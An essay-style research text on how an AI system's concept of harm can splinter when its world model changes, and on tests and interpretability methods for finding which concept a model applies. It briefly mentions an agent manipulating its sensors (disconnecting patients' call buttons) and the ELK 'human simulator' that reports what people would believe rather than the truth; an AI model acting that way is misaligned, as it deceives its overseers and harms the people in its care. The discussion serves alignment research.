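In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) made an early proposal for handling such changes. He considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state in its model of the world. The agent then adopts a better model with different states. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined.

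The agent could avoid the problem if its goal were about its own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because developers care about the outside world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its sensors. For example, a medical system whose goal was to receive no reports of pain could achieve it by disconnecting the call buttons.

His own method translates the new states into old ones and then reuses the old utility function. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and each model gives the probable effects of every action and the probable observations in every state. The method looks for a map *φ*, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction. To test a pair of maps, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates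 the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The same test runs in the other direction, and similar tests compare the predicted observations. The method chooses the two maps that make the total mismatch smallest. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average over the old states *t*:

*U′(s)* = Σ over *t* of *φ(t | s)* × *U(t)*.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map his program found. The last column is an added illustration, in which the agent originally valued the four places at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

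| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if every step right counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, a step near the middle is now worth half as much as a step at either end, so the agent prefers the second place to an even chance of the first or the third, where before it was indifferent. Nobody chose this preference, and spacing the five values evenly would remove it. But doing so requires a view about what the agent's values were for, which the two models do not contain.

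The search is also somewhat arbitrary. De Blanc's program started from random values and found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

A more serious problem for harm is that the map cannot assign different values to states the old model did not distinguish. Suppose the old model has one state for an unresponsive patient, and the new one separates unconscious patients from those who are awake but paralysed. If both new states map to the old one, they get the same utility. The system would then treat operating without anaesthetic as equally acceptable for either patient.

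### Model splintering

De Blanc's method returns a single translation. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong focuses more on cases where several translations seem reasonable. He describes a model as a set of features, a set of environments in which the model works, and probabilities that connect the features. A *refinement* is a model that covers the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A system that refines its model can usually redefine its old reward in terms of the new features in many ways, all of which give the same results in the old environments. *Model splintering* happens when the old features no longer clearly apply in the new model, and a reward splinters when natural ways of redefining it give different results. Armstrong considers only natural redefinitions because there are always unnatural ones, such as quarm.

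Mechanical ventilators made the word "death" ambiguous. Before them, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so it rarely mattered which of them defined death. With a ventilator, a patient's heart could go on beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and an instruction to keep patients alive then had at least two natural readings. By contrast, the discovery that bacteria cause many fevers gave doctors a far better model of illness without making it unclear who had a fever.

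Armstrong suggests that a system should become more cautious, or ask people what they want, when natural versions of its reward disagree. This requires only a way to handle each change as it comes, not a complete definition of harm in advance. The proposal's weak point is its definition of "natural", which depends on how simple a version is and how much disagreement to tolerate. Armstrong leaves both open. A system that considered only one version natural would find no disagreement, so it would not become more cautious or ask.

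### Finding a human category in a machine's model

To give a system a goal about patients, or ask it about them, someone needs to know what in its model corresponds to a patient. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call this problem *ontology identification*. They imagine a system that guards a diamond. People think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the system's model records what is at every point in space. Translating from the model to people's categories is easy here because a program can search the points for the diamond and check which region it is in.

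Finding a familiar category in a system's model can be much harder. Christiano and colleagues consider a model of low-level physics and the question of how many people are in a room. Each layer between the two descriptions, from solid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields, makes the rule that finds people more complicated. They call this rule the *direct translator*. Its main rival is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage, much like the evaluation simulator in the previous section. The human simulator only has to reproduce a person's way of thinking, so it stays the same size however detailed the system's model becomes. If the model is detailed enough, a preference for simple rules in training will favour the human simulator, though developers might hope it would favour the direct translator.

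Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples do not show that failure is likely. They doubt that future systems will represent the world in terms of pure physics, and worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of a system's reasoning correspond to nothing people would recognize as a concept. They think people might quickly recognize the right translation once they found it, because everything would then make sense.

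That hope is more plausible for diamonds than for harm. People agree about what a diamond is, so they could check a proposed translation against many clear cases. A translation of "harm" also has to capture what people care about. *Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses methods that would learn a translation from a narrow set of factual questions. It asks where the information about human values would come from, since the questions were chosen to avoid values. One reply is that it would come from assuming the category has a true boundary and extending the category cautiously from clear cases. That assumption is doubtful for some parts of harm.

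### What a new model can do to the parts of harm

Under Rule B, an act harms a person if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been. Each part of that rule can come to have more than one meaning.

A human patient who is harmed is a living organism, a thinking subject and a being that can suffer, and hospitals rarely need to separate these categories. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks who "us" refers to when people warn that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include AI systems. If we are essentially organisms, "us" excludes all programs, but if we are essentially thinking subjects, it might include some.

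The concept of being "worse off" can also split into several concepts. Pain, for example, normally involves injury, an unpleasant sensation and a wish for it to stop. Some patients on morphine say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, so a system that equated suffering with the sensation would classify the drug as a failure. A detailed model of the brain might divide what we call pain into dozens of processes, and a system would have to determine which of them count and how much.

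The phrase "would otherwise have been" leaves a further choice open. When we say "if the doctor had stayed at home", we can imagine everything else staying roughly as it was. But in a model of every molecule, a vast number of arrangements count as the doctor staying at home. The patient recovers in some of them and slips on the stairs in a few. To compare her actual welfare with the alternative, the system needs a rule for choosing or weighting these arrangements, and two systems with equally accurate physics could use different rules.

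Rule B also assumes that the person in the alternative is the same person as in the actual case. With human bodies this is usually obvious, except in non-identity cases, but it is no longer obvious if someone can copy a mind.

### Copying and deleting a mind

Suppose that a woman's mind runs as a conscious program on a computer, setting aside the dispute over whether that is possible. Two systems both use Rule B, but they have different concepts of what it takes for her to continue to exist.

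- The body concept: she continues only as long as the particular brain or machine that carries her mind still carries it.
- The memory concept: she continues as long as something carries on from her memories, character and plans.

The two concepts agree on murders, accidents and most illnesses, because when a human body dies, the memories in its brain are lost and no other body has them. They already diverge a little on severe dementia, because the brain survives but much of what it carried is gone.

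Now a technician copies the program to a second computer and erases it from the first. The table covers the case in which every copy would have gone on to have a good life.

| What happens | Body concept | Memory concept |
|---|---|---|
| The technician erases the only copy | Harm | Harm |
| The copy starts at the moment the technician erases the original | Harm | No harm |
| Both run for an hour, then the technician erases the original | Harm | Unclear: the loss of an hour, or of a person |
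| Both run for ten years, then the technician erases the original | Harm | Harm |

In the second row, the systems can agree on every physical fact and on how good each life would be. If we put the value of her future at 100, she loses all of it under the body concept and none of it under the memory concept. After ten years apart, the two programs have different friends and memories, so erasing either one destroys a life that nothing else continues.

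This difference would affect how a system runs a data centre. A system with the body concept might refuse to move anyone to a new machine, because it would count every transfer as a death. A system with the memory concept might erase a thousand newly made duplicates of a person to save electricity, as long as it kept one. The two systems would interpret an instruction not to harm the residents differently, although they would judge an ordinary murder in the same way.

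Pain complicates the memory concept further. Suppose a duplicate spends an hour in agony before the technician erases it, and the woman on the other machine remembers nothing. If the system compares only her later welfare with and without that hour, it will find no harm. Most people would probably object, as they would if a surgeon operated without anaesthetic and gave the patient a drug to make her forget. A non-comparative concept of harm counts the hour as harmful because someone was in pain.

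### Cases without a human verdict

In some of these disagreements, one of the systems is mistaken. A system that called it harmless to erase the only copy of a happy person would be wrong about harm as people understand it, at least once they accepted that the program was a person. But people who know all the facts may still firmly disagree about whether it is harmful to erase a copy as its replacement starts. If they do, there are several human concepts of survival, and a system that matches one of them will depart from the others.

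The hour of overlap is harder, because a single person's concept may not settle it. If the woman were identical to the program on each computer, the programs would be identical to each other, but they are in different places and having different thoughts. So she can be at most one of them, though the copy carries on from her memories just as well as the original does. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) describes how Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that identity, which allows only one successor, is not what matters in survival. On his view, what matters is how strongly a later mind is connected to an earlier one, which can vary by degree.

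Work on AI systems faces the same difficulty. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that identity becomes much less clear when exact copies can run in parallel. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, favours an approach closer to the memory concept, partly because AI systems have little physical continuity. That reasoning is sensible for deciding whom to hold responsible for an agent's acts, but it does not settle whether erasing a duplicate harms anyone.

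To tell whether a system is mistaken about a case or the concept of harm doesn't yet settle it, one can give people every relevant fact and see whether their answers become stable. If they keep wavering, more information about how people use the word "harm" will not decide the case. Anyone who labels it is then making a new decision, much as legislators did when they added the loss of brain function to the legal definition of death. Armstrong similarly thinks that there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience could be happy, and that people will have to choose one.

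A system still has to act before anyone has chosen between the concepts. In the data centre, it could pause the original and leave its program on the same machine. Neither concept implies that a short pause kills her, so the system would have time to ask. Pausing is less useful when storage is scarce or the original has urgently asked to keep running.

### Shared categories and surviving differences

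These problems would be less worrying if capable learners tended to arrive at the same categories. John Wentworth has argued for years that they do, because the world contains *natural abstractions*, summaries that are useful to almost anyone trying to predict it. A good deal of everyday evidence supports this view. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. Hu points out that people on different continents all formed a concept of water, and that someone who has never seen an avocado can learn what one is from a short description. But he adds that it would take much longer to explain horses to people who had never met an animal like them. Everyone is in that position with copied minds.

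Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, but explain them with different hidden variables, called *latents*. Each agent's latent has to account for everything the two sets have in common, so that *X₁* and *X₂* are independent once its value is known. Alice's latent is *natural* if its value can also be worked out from either *X₁* or *X₂* alone. For example, temperature is a natural latent for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because it is all they have in common and measuring either part reveals it.

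By the theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The second condition is necessary because Bob could use *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his latent, so Alice's must be computable from each of them alone. If the conditions hold approximately, the result does too, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist.

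Some parts of harm may come close to meeting these conditions. For example, an X-ray or a photograph is often enough to show that someone's nose is broken. Counterfactual harm does not come close, because two models can predict the same recovery rates but give different numbers of patients harmed by the treatment, as with treatment 2. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that one model's category of harmed patients translates into the other's. Agents who shared further assumptions about causes might still be able to translate.

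Evidence from neural networks is similarly mixed. A network represents each input as a point in a space with many dimensions. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of inputs, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and counting only similarity above the level found in shuffled pairs. Much of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

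*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, whether agreement is local or global and whether it concerns links or distances. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, or 204 pairs, on 1,024 pictures with matching text. To measure global agreement, it found the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model and counted the links that two models shared. After correction for chance, all the pairs showed significant agreement on both nearest neighbours and this wider network, and larger models generally agreed more.

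They then required the distances to match as well. When a 10% difference in distance cut the credit for a shared link to about 39%, the average scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for the wider network. When a difference of only 1% had that effect, both fell to about 6%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but larger models' advantage also shrank, which is more telling. You et al. found the same pattern with video and text.

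The models do converge, and further than Gröger and colleagues thought, but mainly on which things are related. For harm, exact distances could matter. Two models might both place the slowed decline close to an injury and to a successful treatment, but only one might count it as harm. This is only a possibility, because neither study examined concepts of harm. The models were also far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026.

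Even complete agreement about categories would not settle the case of the copied mind. Any good model of the data centre would include which machine holds a program and which memories the program has, so it could be used to work out what counts as harm under both the body concept and the memory concept. It would still be unclear which concept a system applies when someone tells it not to harm anyone.

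## Testing with cases that make the concepts disagree

The most direct way to find out which concept of harm a system applies is to describe events to it and record its verdicts. This works only with events on which the concepts give different verdicts. Rule A compares a person with how she was before, and Rule B compares her with how she would otherwise have been. Both rules give the same verdict on a scratch, so the system's verdict on a scratch doesn't show which rule it applies.

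Suppose a system follows one of the two rules but errs in applying it 5% of the time. A thousand verdicts on scratches and lunches give us no more reason to think it follows Rule B, because the same answers are equally likely under Rule A. If it then calls the treatment that slowed a patient's decline harmless, that answer is 19 times as likely under Rule B as under Rule A (95% against 5%). A second such answer raises the ratio to 361, if the errors are independent.

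The wrong system can even do better on familiar cases. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of pets from photographs of wild animals. Pets tend to be photographed by their owners with phones, and wild animals by professionals with better cameras, so a classifier that detects traces of the camera could be more accurate than one that looks at the animals as people do.

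### Building a minimal pair

To build a dividing case, a tester states the rival concepts, finds a feature that matters to only one of them, and changes that feature while keeping everything else the same. The original and changed descriptions form a *minimal pair*. The slowed decline gives one such pair for each rule.

| Patient's welfare | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 before the drug, 35 after it, 20 without it | Harm | No harm |
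| The same, but 50 without it | Harm | Harm |
| The same, but 30 before it | No harm | No harm |

A system that follows Rule B should change its verdict between the first row and the second but not between the first and the third. A system that follows Rule A should do the opposite. The pairs therefore show which comparison a verdict depends on, which a single case can't do.

The three rows don't rule out every simple alternative to Rules A and B. A rule that requires a loss on both comparisons gives the same verdicts as Rule B in all three rows, and a rule that requires a loss on at least one gives the same verdicts as Rule A. Adding the blocked recovery, in which a drug keeps a patient from getting well, separates all four rules. Of the slowed decline and the blocked recovery, Rule A counts only the first as harm, Rule B only the second, the stricter rule neither, and the looser rule both.

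Changing one feature alone is harder in ordinary prose. If the patient would have stayed well without the drug, readers will wonder why the doctor gave it, and some may call the treatment harmful because they think she was reckless. Both versions of the case should therefore state what she knew and what she was trying to do. The philosophers' cases about preemption and missed benefits are useful starting points, but many also vary the agent's motives.

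A tester also needs to know how often a system's verdicts change for no good reason. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on everyday dilemmas from an online forum. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts about who was at fault, which is within the 4% to 13% range for changes when the models were given identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The form of the question mattered even more. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between structured prompts that differed in layout or in whether the explanation came first. A changed verdict on a pair of cases about harm is therefore weak evidence unless such changes are clearly more common than after neutral edits of similar size.

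### Thirty reworded scenarios

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns moral judgement in general. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by people and by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and found a correlation of .95, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the model matched people so closely because similar wording was common in its training data.

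They took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with nearly the same words but a different meaning. Sometimes they changed a single letter, so that a man who cut off an elder's beard to shame him now did it to shave him. They recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

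Four models got the same instructions and some examples of rated scenarios, and answered ten times. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

In one original item, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People rated this −2.36 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.47. In the reworded item, the neighbour is an elderly mosquito. People's average rating rose to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only to −3.28.

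| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

The reworded figure for GPT-3.5 is less certain than the others, because the paper's two tables of correlations do not match on it.

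High correlations were easy to get on the original items because people rated each one clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 2.4. A rater who gave +1 to every good item and −1 to every bad one would have correlated with these averages at about .99.

The lower figures should be compared with .54, the correlation between people's average ratings of the two versions. A model that repeated people's ratings of the original items would have scored .54 on the reworded ones, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that. People's average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's crossed it on none. Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings changed more, though often on different items than people's did. CENTAUR behaved much like the Llama model it came from, so training on millions of human responses seems to have made little difference here.

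### A different concept or a misreading

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. If they are right, the experiment is mostly evidence about how the models process text and only weak evidence about their moral concepts.

Some of GPT-4o-mini's ratings strongly suggest that it misread the item. One original item describes a runner who takes a shortcut during a marathon to win, and the reworded version describes a runner who runs on the course to win. GPT-4o-mini rated the honest runner −3.9, slightly lower than the cheat. It is hard to think of a concept of ethics that would give this result, but the model could easily have rated the usual story and missed the change. It also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners 3.81, against 3.86 for wrongfully convicted ones. Someone who opposes all prisons might rate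 the two about equally, but misreading is the simpler explanation.

Other items could reflect a real difference in values. Changing stray cats to rats in an item about traps raised people's average rating from −2.78 to 1.24 and GPT-4o-mini's rating from −3.96 to −1.59. The model clearly responded to the change, and many people think it is wrong to kill rats.

One could separate the two explanations by asking the model who was trying to enter the elevator before asking for a rating. If it answered "a mosquito" and still rated the act −3.28, misreading would no longer be a good explanation. The prompt in this experiment asked only for ratings. Its examples may also have led the models to expect ordinary scenarios, although the instructions warned that some items would seem bizarre.

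People may also have misread some items. Their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection was 1.76, so some probably read it as helping him across. Others may have assumed good intentions or not known what to make of the question. The human average is a doubtful standard for odd cases like these.

People also disagreed more about the reworded items, and the typical standard deviation of their ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. With nearly 190 people per version, the averages are still fairly precise, so noise does not explain the low correlations. But an average can be far from every individual's view when ratings are as spread out as they were for the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners, which had an average of −1.35 and a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale eight points wide.

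A fairer standard is how well one person's answers predict everyone else's. In their work on images, Golan and colleagues correlate each participant's answers with the average of the others' and call the result a lower bound on the *noise ceiling*, the highest score expected of a model. The averages and spreads in the moral experiment allow a rough estimate of the same figure. On the original items, a typical person's ratings would correlate with the group average at nearly .9. On the reworded items, the correlation would be only about .5 to .6, depending on how much people differ in general harshness.

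By this measure, a correlation of .53 or .64 does not put a model outside the range of ordinary human opinion. The stronger evidence of a difference is that people as a group changed their ratings when the meaning changed, while GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its ratings. It also rated the mosquito case about two standard deviations below the human average. But different people rated the two versions, so the experiment does not show how much any one person's rating would have changed.

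### Later models and changes of context

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment in print with the leading models of 2026. They might well do better, since reasoning before answering gives a model more chance to catch details such as the mosquito. But the closest recent studies suggest that reading the cases more accurately would remove only some of the differences.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save his hostages, breaks a moral rule. The study then changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the reader's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

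The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios also moved in this direction, but the family version affected them most, whereas most models reacted most to the spelled-out benefits. A model's agreement with people on the basic scenarios didn't reliably predict whether the changes that shifted people's answers would also shift the model's. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the basic scenarios and OpenHermes, an older open model, on 35%, but OpenHermes matched people's shifts better on two of the three kinds of change.

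The models answered without explicit reasoning, but Sauter and Schirmer report that enabling it made little difference. The comparison with people is rough because only about 33 people can have seen each version of a scenario, and a correlation across 20 scenarios is imprecise. But the comparison does not depend on odd items or tricks of wording, so it is a useful complement to the mosquito example.

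Asking for more than a verdict can reveal further differences. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used four versions of a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models broadly matched people's ranking of the doctor's character across the versions. But when the doctor reported the fraud, every model rated her as more eager to help others than when she kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while people's ratings of that motive did not change. Instead, people suspected her more of hostility towards her colleagues.

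Wu and Dreher warn that these ratings do not show how either people or models reached their verdicts. The ratings still suggest that tests about harm could usefully ask what the patient lost, and compared with what, since the answers may differ even when the verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is the same. Correlations over a few cases are also weak evidence of agreement. The character ratings from Llama-3.1 8B, one of the five models, correlated with people's at .92, although the model rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically.

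Newer models are not always closer to people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which training raw language models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each new generation. This does not show that newer models judge harm worse, because imitating people is a different task from judging harm correctly.

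### Details that should not matter

Besides using minimal pairs, which change something that should matter under at least one concept of harm, testers can add details that shouldn't matter under any of them. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 such *distractors* in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Half are short texts and half are images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A model might read about a foul smell or a nice picnic before making an unrelated moral choice.

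Unpleasant texts generally made the models less likely to choose the moral action and more likely to condemn other people's behaviour. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2 3B, which became more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action than with no added text, even in easy cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But pleasant and neutral texts also made this model less likely to choose the moral action, and compared with neutral texts, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points. Much of the 30-point drop therefore seems to come from adding any text at all.

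Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change on either dataset in which it judged other people's conduct. In further tests on the easy cases, reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

A system that calls a treatment harmful only after reading about a bad smell is probably misapplying its concept of harm, like someone who forgets to carry when adding, rather than using a concept that includes smells. Some psychological experiments suggest that smells and noise affect people's moral behaviour too, and we don't conclude that their concepts change with the smell. Distractor tests are most useful for measuring how unstable a system's verdicts are, which a tester needs to know before drawing strong conclusions from a minimal pair.

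Even whether a detail is irrelevant can depend on how the question is interpreted. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an earlier bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and affected what he would do. It had apparently taken a question about what to do as one about what someone would be likely to do. Correcting this misunderstanding of the task would be easier than correcting a concept.

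### Disagreement found by a program

People can write minimal pairs only for differences they have thought of, but a program can search for cases where two models disagree without anyone knowing in advance how the models differ. Golan and colleagues did this with classifiers of handwritten digits. Their program starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step until one model confidently classifies it as a 7 and another confidently classifies it as a 3. They call the resulting image a *controversial stimulus*.

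For a choice between harm and no harm, their score for a case *x* reduces to

controversy(*x*) = min{*P*_A(harm | *x*), 1 − *P*_B(harm | *x*)},

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the probabilities that models A and B assign to harm. If A gives a case a 90% probability of harm and B gives it 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8. It is high only when both models are confident and they disagree. To search for disagreements in the other direction, one swaps A and B.

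Once the program has found a case, people judge it, and their answer must count against at least one of the models because the models disagree. Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial images from nine models, mixed with 100 ordinary digits. People saw no digit in many of the images that two standard classifiers confidently read as different digits, which counted against both classifiers. The two models that best predicted people's answers overall were worse than the standard classifiers at predicting their answers to ordinary digits. No model reached the noise ceiling, which is the best prediction possible given how much people's answers vary.

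One could adapt the method to harm by training one model to follow Rule A and another to follow Rule B, generating thousands of descriptions of events, and keeping those with the highest scores. This search would probably find cases of slowed decline and blocked recovery, perhaps in settings that no philosopher has considered. It could also produce descriptions so strange that people have no settled view of them. It would also miss any mistake that both models share, because they wouldn't disagree about it.

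Another method needs only one set of labelled training data. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use the example of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. They train a network with several output layers, or *heads*, each trained to label these photographs correctly. They also train the heads towards statistically independent answers on a separate set of unlabelled photographs, which includes cows on sand. One head may then learn to classify by animal and another by background.

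Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answers would rely on the same features. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets most of them right. In one experiment a single label was enough. In a harder task, where the training photographs always showed water birds on water and land birds on land, the chosen head got 82% right on its worst combination of bird and background. When they chose between two independently trained networks in the same way, the figure was 36%.

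For harm, the unlabelled cases would have to include patients whose welfare would have changed anyway. The method's main advantage is that nobody would need to label these cases in advance or even know which they were. But with only two heads, one might learn Rule A and the other tissue damage, and using the labels to choose between them would only give the better of two wrong concepts.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

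A correct definition of harm is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It calls a small set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept. Such sets are possible because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model that misunderstands in other ways can answer the keystone questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which the paper calls *potemkin understanding*.

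"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would misclassify half. The paper reports this error rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. The models also failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example.

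The study did not test people on the same tasks, and students do learn definitions they cannot use, so the contrast between models and people may be smaller than the theory implies. The models it tested are also well behind those of late 2026. The theory also assumes a single correct interpretation, but people who reflect carefully on harm still defend different ones. Any keystone for harm would need to include a case like the slowed decline. Otherwise, a person could pass it with either Rule A or Rule B.

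Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but different concept or no consistent concept. They had each model produce examples and non-examples of a concept and later classify them. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the other models at using concepts it had defined correctly. A stable concept that differs from the human one would explain this pattern, but so could repeated mistakes.

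The same test would be weak for harm if the model chose its own examples. A system asked for a harmful act would probably describe something like a scratch and later agree that it was harmful, whether it follows Rule A, follows Rule B, or switches between them in difficult cases. To learn whether its concept is stable, a tester would have to ask it about several versions of the slowed decline and see whether the answers matched.

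### What a passed test leaves open

If a system gives the expected answer on every pair, that is good evidence against the rival concepts the pairs were built to detect, but little evidence against any others. For example, a rule that agrees with Rule B about drugs but uses a different baseline for money would pass a test made up entirely of cases about patients.

A system that passes every test case may still fail on other cases of the same kind. If it passes 30 cases drawn at random from a pool, it could still fail on nearly 10% of that pool, because a system with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 30. With 300 cases, the corresponding failure rate is about 1%. Neither failure rate applies to cases outside the pool, and a search for profitable plans may lead a system to those cases.

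The answers also show only how the system judges harm when asked, and it may use a different concept when it chooses what to do. A better test would give the system a task where one option is a treatment that slows a decline, without mentioning harm. Its choice would still reflect other goals, so the tester would need a matched task that differed only in the baseline.

Good test cases also become less useful once they are published, because later models may train on them. A system could learn the expected answers to a published set of slowed declines and still use Rule A everywhere else, so the set would no longer show which concept the system uses. Testers therefore need a supply of new, private cases with different people, injuries and settings, so that a correct answer depends on the comparison and not on memory of the story.

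## Examining how a model represents harm internally

Besides recording a model's verdicts, researchers with access to its internals can try to find out which facts about a case it represents and which of them affect the verdict. This work belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and point out that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

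### Probes, patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, it has a long list of numbers for each token, called that token's *hidden state*. Components called *attention heads* add information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state. The model's next token depends on the hidden state of the last one.

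A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from hidden states. To build one for harm, a researcher runs the model on a few hundred labelled descriptions of events, saves the hidden state *h* at the end of each, and fits a rule such as

harm if *w* · *h* + *c* > 0,

where training sets the numbers *w* and *c*. If the probe gets new descriptions right, the hidden state contains information that predicts the label. The model may still not use that information. Barez and colleagues say that researchers built up a rich catalogue of such information between 2016 and 2019, and warn that one has to think carefully about what its presence shows.

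*Activation patching* tests whether a component affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on both versions of a minimal pair, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. *Ablation* removes a component's output, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, to measure how much the answer depends on it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is another network, trained to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

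*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + ..., where most of the weights *a* are zero.

The vectors *f* are called *features*. Researchers label each feature, for example as "injury", by looking at which inputs activate it. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require them to decide in advance what to look for, but it misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The slowed decline case shows what these methods could reveal about how a concept is structured. The patient's welfare without treatment is 20 in the first version and 50 in the second. This difference changes the verdict under Rule B (worse off than otherwise) but not under Rule A (worse off than before).

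| Method | If the system follows Rule A | If the system follows Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to read the untreated level | May succeed | May succeed |
| Look for a feature that tracks the untreated level | May find one | May find one |
| Copy the activity that carries the untreated level from the second version into the first | Verdict stays "harm" | Verdict moves from "no harm" to "harm" |
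| Ablate the components that carry the untreated level | Verdict stays "harm" | Verdict becomes unreliable |

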